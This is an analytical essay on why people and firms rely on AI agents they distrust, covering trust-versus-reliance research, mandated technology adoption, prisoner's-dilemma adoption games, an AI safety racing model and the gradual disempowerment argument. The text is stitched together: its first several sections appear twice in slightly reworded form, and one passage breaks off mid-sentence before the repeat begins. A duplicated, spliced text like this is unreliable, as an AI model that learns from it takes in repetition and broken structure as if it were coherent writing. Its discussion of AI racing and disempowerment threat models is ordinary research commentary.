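# Relying on AI agents one distrusts: adoption under competitive pressure and what it does to checking

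## What reluctant reliance means and how it is measured

Reluctant reliance means using a tool that one distrusts and would use less if the pressure to use it went away. It is older than artificial intelligence, since employers have long chosen the systems their staff work with. The stakes are higher with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input, using tools to do things like edit code or send messages. An agent can finish a good deal of work before anyone looks at it. A user who distrusts the agent has a reason to check that work, but the pressure that made her use it may also leave her no time to check.

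Suppose a programmer maintains a company's billing software. She has seen the company's coding agent call a function that did not exist, and she expects it to make similar mistakes again. Her employer requires her to use the agent anyway, and her manager gets a weekly count of the changes she makes with it. The agent produces a change that touches nine files and passes the automatic tests. Reading it properly would take an hour and add nothing to her count. She can read it, or she can approve it and start on the next job. We cannot tell which she will do from her opinion of the agent alone.

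### Why trust and reliance come apart

Trust is a user's expectation that a tool will do the task well, while reliance is acting on the tool's output or letting the tool act. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic machinery, Lee and See distinguished the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and wrote that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the automation and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect the intention to rely on it, and a lack of time can prevent operators from acting on that intention.

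When operators are free to choose, their attitudes predict much of their reliance on automation. Lee and See report an experiment with a simulated plant in which a model of how trust changes over time accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in operators' reliance on automatic control. Operators with little trust in the controller and much confidence in themselves tended to use manual control. An order to use the machine would change these operators' behaviour most, and their attitude could then no longer be inferred from their reliance.

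Distrust has two meanings in this literature. Lee and See define it as trust that falls short of what the machine can do. By that definition, a programmer who correctly expects an unreliable agent to fail does not distrust it. For reluctant users, the more useful meaning is the expectation that the tool will often fail or mislead, whether or not that expectation is correct. Finding out whether it is correct requires measuring the tool's performance. Identifying algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better, also requires that measurement, so a survey that finds widespread distrust does not by itself show aversion.

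The standard terms for bad reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures, and disuse is neglect or underuse. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is an example of misuse. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. Paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers are an example of disuse. Lee and See attribute misuse to too much trust and disuse to too little.

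The programmer who approves nine files unread does not fit that scheme, because her behaviour is misuse but her attitude is distrust. This combination may have had so little attention partly because the definitions assume a choice. Parasuraman and Riley define use as the *voluntary* activation or disengagement of automation, and *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) deals with people who can choose a manual or less advanced method instead. The causes of misuse it lists include failing to notice that both options exist and misjudging how useful each one is, but a worker under orders may make neither mistake. Parasuraman and Riley call the employer's part "abuse", meaning that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and add that it can promote both misuse and disuse.

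### Checking and deference

Checking is any effort to find errors in an agent's work. It includes monitoring (watching the agent work) and review (inspecting the result). Deference is accepting the output without checking it. A person can rely on an agent for everything she produces and still check every line, so a high rate of use does not measure deference.

Whether people who distrust a machine watch it more closely needs to be measured, because the evidence is mixed. Lee and See note that operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even though the machine occasionally fails. But they also report a 1993 experiment that scored participants on "complacency", a general readiness to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers caught 53.4 percent of its failures and low scorers caught 18.7 percent. Lee and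 See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using. I would not apply this result directly to AI agents, since a general disposition to trust automation differs from a low opinion of one particular tool.

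## What reluctant reliance means and how it is measured

Reluctant reliance is the use of a tool by someone who distrusts it and would use it less if the pressure to use it went away. This situation is older than AI, since employers have long chosen the systems their staff use. The stakes are higher with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks of several steps, such as editing code or sending messages, with limited human input. An agent can finish a good deal of work before anyone looks at it. Distrust gives users a reason to check that work, but the pressure that made them use the agent may leave them no time to do so.

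Suppose a programmer maintains a company's billing software. She has seen the company's coding agent call a function that did not exist, and she expects similar errors in the future. Her employer requires her to use the agent anyway, and her manager gets a weekly count of the changes she makes with it. The agent produces a change that touches nine files and passes the automatic tests. Reading it properly would take an hour and add nothing to her count. Her distrust of the agent does not determine whether she will read the change properly or just approve it and start on the next job.

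### Why trust and reliance come apart

Trust is a user's expectation that a tool will do the task well. Reliance is acting on the tool's output, or letting the tool act. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic machinery, distinguishes the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this model, and reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the automation and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect the intention to rely on it, and a shortage of time can prevent operators from acting on that intention.

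When operators are free to choose, their attitudes predict much of their reliance on automation. Lee and See report an experiment with a simulated plant in which a model of how trust changes over time accounted for 60 to 86 percent of the variation in operators' reliance on automatic control. Operators with little trust in the controller and high confidence in themselves tended to use manual control. An order to use automatic control would change these operators' behaviour most, and their reliance would then no longer reflect their attitude.

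Distrust has two meanings. Lee and See define it as a calibration error, in which trust falls short of what the machine can do. By that definition, a programmer who correctly expects an unreliable agent to fail does not distrust it. The more useful definition for reluctant users is the expectation, correct or not, that the tool will often fail or mislead. Determining whether that expectation is correct requires measuring the tool's performance. Identifying algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better, also requires measuring performance, so a survey that finds widespread distrust does not by itself establish aversion.

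The standard terms for bad reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring, and disuse is neglect or underuse. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day before it ran aground. Paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers are an example of disuse. Lee and See connect these behaviours to attitudes: too much trust may lead to misuse, and too little to disuse.

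The programmer who approves nine files unread does not fit that scheme, because her behaviour is misuse but her attitude is distrust. The combination may be hard to place partly because the definitions assume a choice. Parasuraman and Riley define use as the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation, and *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) deals with cases where people can choose a manual or less advanced method instead. The chapter's list of causes of misuse includes failing to notice that both options exist and misjudging how useful each one is. A worker ordered to use the automation may make neither mistake. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for the employer's part, when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. They add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

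### Checking and deference

Checking is any effort to find errors in an agent's work. It includes watching the agent as it works (monitoring) and inspecting the result (review). Deference is accepting the output without checking it. A person can rely on an agent for everything she produces and still check every line, so a high rate of use is not evidence of deference.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who distrust a machine watch it more closely. Lee and See note that operators may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even though the machine occasionally fails. But they also report a 1993 experiment that points the other way. Researchers scored participants on "complacency", a general readiness to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers noticed 53.4 percent of its failures and low scorers noticed 18.7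 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine. The result does not apply directly to the programmer, because a general disposition differs from a low opinion of one tool, but it is a reason not to assume that her distrust makes her check more closely.

How well people monitor automation seems to depend heavily on what else they have to do. Participants detected almost all failures when monitoring was their only task, but missed more when they also had other tasks and the automation was highly reliable. Researchers found the same effect when they repeated the experiment with experienced pilots and with rare faults. This decline in monitoring when automation usually works and other tasks compete for attention is called automation complacency. For the programmer, the competing task is the next job in the queue, and whether the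 hour of reading is worth it depends on how serious a missed error would be as well as on her distrust.

### Four pressures and four responses

Pressure to use an agent comes from at least four sources, which differ in what it takes to satisfy them. One is a usage mandate, an employer's requirement to use AI. Any use satisfies a mandate on its own, but employers often back it with a quota, a ranking or a performance review, and the worker then has to produce whatever the employer measures.

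Competitive pressure is the expected loss from not using a tool that rivals or colleagues use. Only results relieve it, since a customer does not care how often a supplier used its coding agent. In models of the payoffs, such pressure can lead to a collective trap, where each person uses a product because others do, though all would prefer that nobody used it. Colleagues' norms are the remaining source of pressure, and visible use may be enough to satisfy them. Norms can also discourage use. A legal expert interviewed for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work.

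In practice these pressures arrive together. A firm that fears its rivals may order employees to use AI and set a quota for it. A survey that asks employees whether they feel pressure to use AI won't distinguish these pressures, even though they reward different conduct. A quota rewards gaming, which means using AI to meet a usage target rather than to do the work. Competition gives no reason for gaming, but if speed wins customers, it gives a strong reason to skip reading the AI's output.

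Besides checking, deference and gaming, a reluctant user can respond with avoidance, which means keeping important work away from the tool. One person can do all four in a day. The programmer might read the billing change line by line, approve a change to the documentation unread, have the agent reformat some comments to raise her usage count, and write the refund logic by hand because she will not let the agent near it. Her manager's count includes the first three as identical uses of the agent and omits the refund logic, where her distrust had its largest effect. Avoidance also makes the agent look more reliable than it is, because any error rate the company calculates will cover only the work its staff were willing to hand over.

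### What research on required technology measured

Researchers studying office software encountered unwilling users decades ago. In 1989 Fred Davis published the technology acceptance model, which predicts whether people will use a system at work from how much they believe it would improve their job performance (perceived usefulness) and how little effort they believe it would take to use (perceived ease of use). An early test followed 107 students who were new to a word processor and free not to use it. The model accounted for roughly half of the variation among them.

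Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002), in *Do I really have to?*, pointed out that researchers had tested such models mainly where adoption was voluntary, while many organisations require it. They ran a field study of a mandatory system in the banking industry and found that the relationships within the models differed there.

A year later, *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) reported a larger comparison. It tracked 215 employees of four organisations who were learning a new system. The system was optional for 119 of them and compulsory for the other 96, who were account managers at a bank and accountants in public administration. All answered questionnaires after training, a month later and three months later, and system logs recorded how long each person used the software. The study tested, among other things, the effect of social influence,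 meaning the sense that important people think one should use the system. Social influence had no detectable effect on intentions to use the system where it was optional, but it had a temporary effect where use was compulsory. In the simplest of the eight models compared, the coefficient linking social influence to intention in the compulsory settings was 0.20 after training and 0.21 at one month, then 0.05 at three months, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient for perceived usefulness rose from 0.42 to 0.60 over the same period.

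Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the early effect to compliance, in which people change what they intend to do because someone can reward or punish them, while their beliefs about the system stay the same. This comes close to reluctant reliance. They attribute the later fading to experience, which gives workers their own grounds for judging the tool. Experience may explain it, but the order to use the system was still in force at three months. The fading shows that workers who felt more social influence no longer had stronger intentions to use the system than those who felt less, which does not mean that they had stopped complying or had come to like it. Users' views can also worsen with time. *User adoption of mandatory enterprise technology* (2012) found that stockbrokers' view of a system they had to use grew more negative.

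These models explain people's intentions to use a system and how much they use it, but not whether they check its output. Where a job requires the system, use is weak evidence of what people think of it. People required to use a system still vary in how long they use it, and intentions predicted logged time about as well in the compulsory settings as in the optional ones. But logged time doesn't show whether an accountant verified the figures or clicked through them.

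The questionnaires have the same gap. Venkatesh and colleagues combined the eight models into one, whose strongest predictor is "performance expectancy", the belief that using the system will improve one's job performance. Its four final items ask whether the system is useful in the job, speeds up tasks, raises productivity, and improves the chance of a raise. The original pool also included items about the quality of the work, but the researchers dropped them when they kept only the items with the best statistical fit. An employee who thinks a tool is poor but knows that managers reward its use could honestly agree with the item about the raise. The combined model accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in intentions, a very high figure for behavioural research, but it was never meant to measure what people do with the output. The researchers acknowledged that almost nobody had studied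 how acceptance affects results, and that the benefit of use was an assumption still to be tested.

Research on AI at work has kept much of this framework. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026), in *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations*, reviewed 197 articles and distinguished three concepts, none of which is checking: acceptance (willingness to use AI, usually measured by survey), adoption (the decision to implement it, often reported as a share of active users) and usage (how intensively and how often people engage with it). They found that trust was the predictor of adoption identified most often and concluded that it is a precondition for meaningful adoption, quoting a Cisco executive: "If people don't trust it, they won't use it." A correlation between trust and use cannot establish that trust is a precondition, because a large minority could still use the tool daily while trusting it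 little, for example because their employer ordered them to.

Yu and colleagues offer a closer definition. They separate an organisation's decision to buy an AI tool from an individual's decision to consult it, and both from reliance, which they define as the rate at which people replace their initial judgement with the AI's recommendation. This definition suits a doctor who reads a scan, sees the software's opinion and then keeps or changes her own, but it suits an agent badly. The programmer had no initial judgement about the nine files because the agent wrote the change before she had thought about it. She can only form an independent opinion of the code while checking it.

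### What a decisive study would measure

To determine whether pressure makes distrustful users more careful or less careful, a study would need five measurements from the same people. Each measurement has an easier substitute, and most of the available evidence comes from these substitutes.

| Quantity | A measurement that would serve | A common substitute and its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | The user's estimate, before the task, of how often this agent errs on this kind of work | A general question about trust in AI, which may concern other tools or other fears |
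| Pressure | An order or quota that researchers assign at random | Asking whether people feel pressure, which mixes its sources |
| Use | A record of which tasks went to the agent and which the user kept back | Hours or logins, which miss avoidance and include gaming |
| Checking | What the user opened, read, ran or tested before accepting the work | The user's own report of how carefully she reviews |
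| Errors caught | The share of known errors that the user found before accepting the work | A count of corrections, which also rises when the agent gets worse |

Distrust and checking have to be measured in the same people, because averages from separate groups don't show how the two are related. If one survey finds that half of programmers distrust their agent and another finds that half review its code, it could be that all the distrustful programmers review the code or that none of them do. Distrust also has to be measured before checking begins, because users who check find errors, which lower their trust. Researchers who ask about distrust only afterwards may mistake a result of checking for its cause.

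Studies should record how much people check separately from how many errors they catch, because people can put effort into checking and still miss errors. For example, a tired reviewer may spend a full hour on nine files and miss the one wrong line.

The hardest part of measuring reluctant reliance is finding a comparison group. Without a quota, the people who distrust the agent most will stop using it, so there is no way to observe how they check its work. The remaining users will be more trusting on average, and comparing them with a group under quota would confuse the effect of pressure with a change in who uses the tool. One remedy is to give everyone the same agent-written work, with known errors in it, and vary only the quota and the time available. This isolates the effect on checking but can't measure avoidance, so the study would need a second stage in which participants choose which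 tasks to give the agent.

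## Why people and firms adopt tools they distrust

A firm can expect a tool to do it more harm than good and still have a sound reason to adopt it, if staying out while its rivals adopt would harm it even more. This can happen without anyone misjudging the tool or ordering its use. Economists study such situations with small games, in which each player's payoff depends on what the others choose.

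### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms sell billing software, and each must decide whether to let a coding agent write most of its code. The managers of both firms distrust the agent. The numbers here are illustrative and in arbitrary units. Using the agent saves a firm labour worth v = 2, and the expected harm from bugs and repairs is r = 3. A firm that adopts alone also gains a = 2 by taking customers from its rival. A firm that abstains alone loses b = 2.

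If neither firm adopts, both get 0. If only one adopts, it gets v − r + a = 1 and the other gets −b = −2. If both adopt, neither has an advantage, and each gets v − r = −1.

A firm does better by adopting the agent whether or not its rival does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival abstains, and −1 instead of −2 if the rival adopts. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms adopt and end up worse off than if the agent had never come on the market. Both judged the agent correctly, but their usage looks the same in the vendor's records as that of satisfied customers. The dilemma arises whenever the tool's net harm, r − v, is above zero but smaller than both a and b.

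Small changes in the numbers produce quite different situations.

| One firm's payoff | r = 3, a = 2 | r = 3, a = 0.5 | r = 1, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It adopts alone | 1 | −0.5 | 3 |
| It abstains alone | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Both adopt | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose customers are slow to switch suppliers, so that a sole adopter gains only a = 0.5. Adopting alone now loses money, so neither firm wants to go first, but if one adopts, the other does better to follow, since −1 is better than −2. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice: both abstain, or both adopt. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A manager does better to adopt if she thinks the chance that her rival will adopt is above one in three, so a rumour could lead both firms to adopt. Jedlička (2026), in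 *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who believe that a sound bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail.

When a is 0.5, assuring each firm that the other will abstain is enough, because neither then has a reason to adopt. The same assurance doesn't work when a is 2, because a firm that knows its rival will abstain still gains 1 by adopting. In that case, the payoffs have to change, through a law, a contract with damages, or a charge on adoption. Any charge above 1 makes abstaining the better choice whatever the rival does.

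In the last column, the managers' distrust is mistaken. They believe that r is 3, but it is 1. They adopt anyway because of rivalry, and each firm gains 1. A ban would take away that gain, and the right remedy is evidence about how often the agent fails. Firms can get that evidence from a trial or from use itself. In a workplace experiment described later, required use corrected mistaken distrust. Without a rival, the same managers might never have tried the agent. The right remedy therefore depends on the true value of r.

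### Automation races and the treadmill

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a prisoner's dilemma of this kind for any number of competing firms. In the model, a firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings on wages, but the displaced workers spend less, and every firm in the sector shares the lost demand. With seven equal firms, each bears a seventh of the loss it causes.

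In one of their numerical examples, AI does a task for 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay. Automating a task saves the firm 70 percent of a wage but reduces the sector's sales by 35 percent of a wage. In a market with very many firms, each firm ignores the lost sales and automates twice as many tasks as would maximise the firms' joint profit. A monopolist automates only the profit-maximising number of tasks because it bears the whole loss in sales.

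Firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model automate too much even when they all understand the problem, because discussing it doesn't change which choice is most profitable. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas contrast this with a coordination failure, where firms only need to agree on which outcome to aim for. A tax on profits doesn't help, since a firm that keeps a fixed share of its profit still gains by maximizing it. Giving workers shares in the firm reduces the excess automation but doesn't eliminate it. In the model, only a charge on each automated task, equal to the loss the firm imposes on others, brings automation down to the efficient level. Likewise, a charge on the billing firms would have to fall on their use of the agent, because a tax on profit wouldn't change whether adopting the agent is more profitable than abstaining.

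In 1958 the economist Willard Cochrane described a similar pressure in farming, which he called the agricultural treadmill. The first farmer to use a better technique produces more cheaply, sells at the old price and keeps the difference. As other farmers adopt it, total output rises and the price falls. Eventually farmers need the technique just to cover their costs, and those who never adopted it tend to sell their land.

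Cochrane's farmers had no need to distrust the new technique, which worked as promised. The treadmill shows how adopters can end up no better off even with a tool that works, because the benefit passes to buyers in lower prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find a similar effect, which they call a Red Queen effect. As AI improves, each firm has more reason to automate to gain market share, but the gains cancel once every firm has done so. The two-firm game leaves out buyers, who matter to any judgement of it. If the agent is good, a pact between the two firms not to use it is a cartel that denies buyers the benefit.

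### Measuring a collective trap

A game-theoretic model can prove that a trap is possible. To find out whether people are in one, researchers have to compare the price people put on giving up a product alone with the price they put on everyone giving it up. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that made this comparison with more than 1,000 American college students.

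The researchers first asked how much money a student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students carried on as usual. They told participants they would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it, so a student who exaggerated risked missing an offer she would have liked. Users wanted $55 on average to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers said they would also ask the other participants at the university to deactivate, the averages fell to $39 and $37, since a platform is worth less with fewer people on it.

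The last question was about a deactivation covering every participant at the university, including the student answering. TikTok users would have paid $24 on average for this, although they wanted $55 to leave alone. Instagram users would have paid $6. Students who did not use the platforms were even keener, with 83 percent of those without TikTok and 56 percent of those without Instagram willing to pay something. Other people's use therefore made non-users worse off, which corresponds to b in the game.

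How many users are trapped depends on the measure. By the payment test, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform. When the researchers asked students whether they would prefer a world without it, 33 percent of TikTok users and 57 percent of Instagram users said yes, which reverses the order of the two platforms. Only 5 percent wanted a world without Maps, an app with no social side that the researchers included for comparison. The two measures may differ partly because the payment test concerned four weeks without the app on one campus, rather than a world without it. A good share of users do seem to be trapped, but the size of that share is uncertain.

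Employers could ask programmers the same two questions: how much they would need to be paid to work without the coding agent for a month, and how much they would pay or accept for their whole team to do so. The answers might be very different from the students'. Of the Instagram users who wished it gone, 76 percent gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying, whereas a programmer risks losing a promotion.

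### Parents who buy AI they would ban

A related team ran a version of the social media study with generative AI (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*). The people under pressure were parents of teenagers. In the main experiment, 993 American parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. Each parent gave four prices, one each for 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of teenagers in their state using AI. As in the earlier study, the payment rules made it costly for participants to misstate their price.

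Willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for each ten-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers. An increase in use from 20 to 80 percent therefore raised it by about $11, or more than 60 percent.

The experiment also included a warning meant to create distrust. All the parents read that AI improves writing and language work while students are using it. A random half also read the warning, which described a field experiment in which students with free access to AI scored nearly 20 percent lower on quantitative reasoning when they later had to work without it. On average, the warning moved parents from expecting AI to help such skills to expecting it to harm them. It also raised the share who would prefer that no student use AI from 44 to 57 percent. But it lowered what they would pay by only 36 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

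This fits the prisoner's dilemma, which predicts that information will change what people want for everyone but not what they buy themselves. However, the warning had a somewhat larger effect on demand in a second experiment, which left out the sentence about short-term benefits. When the researchers asked 458 parents why they let their child use AI while preferring a ban, about 20 percent mentioned falling behind. This was the most common answer, but most parents gave other reasons, such as use outside schoolwork or having no control over the child.

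Parents might also pay more because they take other families' use as a sign that the product is good. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues told some parents in a new group that 40 percent of teenagers in their state used AI, and told the others 80 percent. Parents who heard the higher figure rated the product's quality no differently and were no less inclined to ban it. The researchers conclude that pressure drives the effect rather than learning from others. But the test was fairly weak, because the two messages moved parents' beliefs about use by only 15 points. At the earlier rate, that would change willingness to pay by less than $3, and any change in perceived quality behind so small an effect would be hard to detect.

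These parents feared for their children's skills, which is different from expecting a tool to make mistakes. They were also buying a subscription rather than supervising an agent. The experiment is evidence that competition can keep demand up when trust falls, but it did not measure checking.

### Racing by cutting safety

In the two-firm game, each firm chooses only whether to adopt, but a competitor can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that second choice for teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

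In their model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. The enmity e ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

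Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts safety slightly becomes more likely to win, which is worth more to it the greater its enmity, e. The cut also increases its risk of disaster, but only if it wins, and its chance of winning is 1/n. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so cutting safety adds less to the risk it faces.

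Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the chance of disaster under three states of knowledge. The table applies them with μ = 2, so dropping all precautions is worth as much as half the range of capability.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
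| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Enmity raises the danger throughout, and adding teams also raises it at this μ. More surprisingly, teams can be safer when they don't know where they stand. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

More teams can lower the risk in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. This is because only weak teams cut corners under those conditions, and a weak team rarely wins when there are more teams.

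The incentive to gamble depends largely on the assumption that there will be a single winner. A Lawfare critique of the race metaphor points out that competition in AI has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy what a leader learns, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover ahead. Each of these makes winning less valuable and so weakens that incentive. The case reports later on cover how AI laboratories have actually behaved under competition.

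### When the corner cut is checking

Now suppose both billing firms have adopted the agent, and each can skimp on reading the agent's code before release. The structure is similar, since a firm that skips the reading ships sooner. But several features of the model change, and their effects do not all go in the same direction.

Capability probably matters less, because two firms that rent the same agent from the same vendor get much the same ability from it. This corresponds to a low μ in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the only equilibrium near μ = 0 is to take no precautions. By analogy, the more similar rivals' agents are, the more winning a customer depends on the speed gained by skipping review.

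In the model, a team suffers fully from the disaster it causes, which gives it some reason for restraint. But a programmer who approves a faulty billing change may suffer very little, because the customer pays the wrong invoice and the employer pays for the repair. She therefore has less reason to hold back than a team in the model, unless her employer makes her bear the consequences of her errors.

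Unchecked code usually causes many limited losses rather than one final disaster. Unlike the teams in the model, which choose only once, a firm that loses a client over a bad invoice can bring back review the following week. Firms also aren't competing for a single prize, so one that ships a week late is still in business.

Rules about checking are harder to enforce than rules about adoption. Using an agent leaves records that a regulator or an industry body could count. But an hour of careful reading leaves nearly the same records as an hour with the file merely open on the screen. Two firms that both wanted more review could therefore agree to it, but neither could tell whether the other was keeping the agreement.

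### Handing over decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the competitive argument from firms to whole societies. Institutions have served people's interests partly because they could not run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and officials. The paper argues that as AI takes over more of these roles, people lose influence over institutions even if no AI system ever seizes power.

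An organisation that lets AI make decisions can act faster and more cheaply than one in which a person approves each step, so strict human oversight becomes a competitive handicap. Organisations that resist lose ground, and those that survive are the ones that handed over the most. Their leaders need not trust the AI to adopt it, because fear of a rival that uses it is enough. Gradual disempowerment is worse than the −1 outcome of the two-firm game, because the two firms can still drop the agent if a law or contract lets them do so together, while in gradual disempowerment people also lose the means of passing such a law.

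Jedlička objects that the argument by Kulveit and colleagues contains only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose work or influence notice and organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds under the institutions of the United States, the European Union and China, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe global and permanent disempowerment.

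The writers' strike is the most relevant of these cases because a collective contract is a binding agreement, the kind that alters the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. The machine-breakers are weaker evidence, since Jedlička concedes that their direct effect was often short-lived. Jedlička also lists lock-in, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Under lock-in, a choice becomes hard to reverse once routines and investments depend on it, as with railway gauges. A firm that has laid off its reviewers cannot quickly return to reviewing, even if its rivals would agree to do the same.

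### Slow adoption and surviving abstainers

All these arguments hold only if people and firms that don't adopt the tools are harmed, and harmed soon. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute both points in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that buying a tool takes a day but reorganising work around it takes years. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the jobs. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours. The argument about reorganisation does not depend on these figures, which predate the spread of capable coding agents. Later surveys, covered in the next part of the evidence, are a better guide to current use.

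Narayanan and Kapoor also expect poorly controlled AI to be too error-prone to make business sense. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively, became the leader in safety and outlasted bolder rivals. Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

In the game, this objection amounts to a smaller b. If b is 0.5 and the other numbers keep their original values, a firm whose rival has adopted loses 0.5 by abstaining and 1 by adopting, so it abstains. The trap no longer holds, and one firm adopts the agent and takes on its risks while the other continues with a slightly smaller business.

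Waymo is a special case, though, because it held back on deployment while competing hard on the technology, and a licensing regulator punished its rivals' failures. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to the bottom on safety have been common, from steamboats to meatpacking, and say these races end when regulation makes companies bear the consequences of their own carelessness. They say this has not happened in social media, partly because harms are so hard to trace to a product. AI agents' work will include some harms that are easy to trace and others that are not. A client can trace a wrong invoice to a particular change in the code, but not the slow decline of a program that nobody on the staff understands any more.

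### Imitation without rivalry

Firms may also adopt a tool because others have, even when they are not losing customers to rivals. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations facing uncertainty tend to copy others that seem successful or legitimate. A manager who cannot tell whether an agent is worth buying may treat a competitor's purchase as evidence that it is, although the competitor may also have been copying someone else. Copying also protects the manager's career, because a failure is easier to excuse when the whole industry shares it.

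Imitation looks just like competitive pressure from outside, and managers may describe both as a fear of falling behind. They differ in the true value of b. If b is close to zero but managers believe it is 2, they will act as if trapped, and they need to find out what happened to the firms that abstained rather than be given a tax or a binding agreement. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that fear of falling behind also drives firms to invest in AI, but their experiments tested parents, whose children really do compete for grades.

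Comparing organisations with and without competitors can separate the two explanations. A municipal water utility cannot lose its customers to a neighbouring utility that uses AI agents. If such utilities adopt agents as fast as software firms with similar work to automate, competition for customers explains little of the adoption.

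## When distrust should lead to checking

A small calculation shows how a purely self-interested user would weigh her distrust of an agent against the pressure on her time. It also gives a baseline for judging real behaviour, since calling a user careless requires some idea of how much checking would have been sensible.

### A rule for one change

As an illustration, suppose the programmer must either check a change from the agent or accept it unread. She does better to check it when

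p × d × L > w × t

Here p is her estimate of the chance that the change contains an error, and d is the chance that a check would find it. L is how much worse off she would be if the error got through than if she fixed it now. The check takes time t, and w is the value of that time to her. Distrust means a high p. Pressure mostly raises w, because she could use the time she spends reading to work toward her quota or on a job that a customer is waiting for.

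Suppose a user thinks the agent's output has a 10% chance of being wrong (p = 0.10), a check would catch an error 80% of the time (d = 0.8), and a missed error would cost her $200 (L). If a check takes ten minutes and her time is worth $60 an hour, checking saves her $16 on average and costs $10, so she should check. If a deadline doubles the value of her time, the check costs $20 and she should skip it. If she then sees the agent make another mistake and raises p to 0.15, checking saves her $24 on average and is worthwhile again. But if her employer will cover half of any loss, it saves her only $12, so she should skip it.

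The break-even value of p is 6.25 percent at the start, 12.5 percent after the deadline, and 25 percent once the employer also absorbs half the loss. At 25 percent, a programmer who expects one change in five to be wrong still does best for herself by approving the agent's changes unread, and anyone who saw only her approvals would think she trusted the agent.

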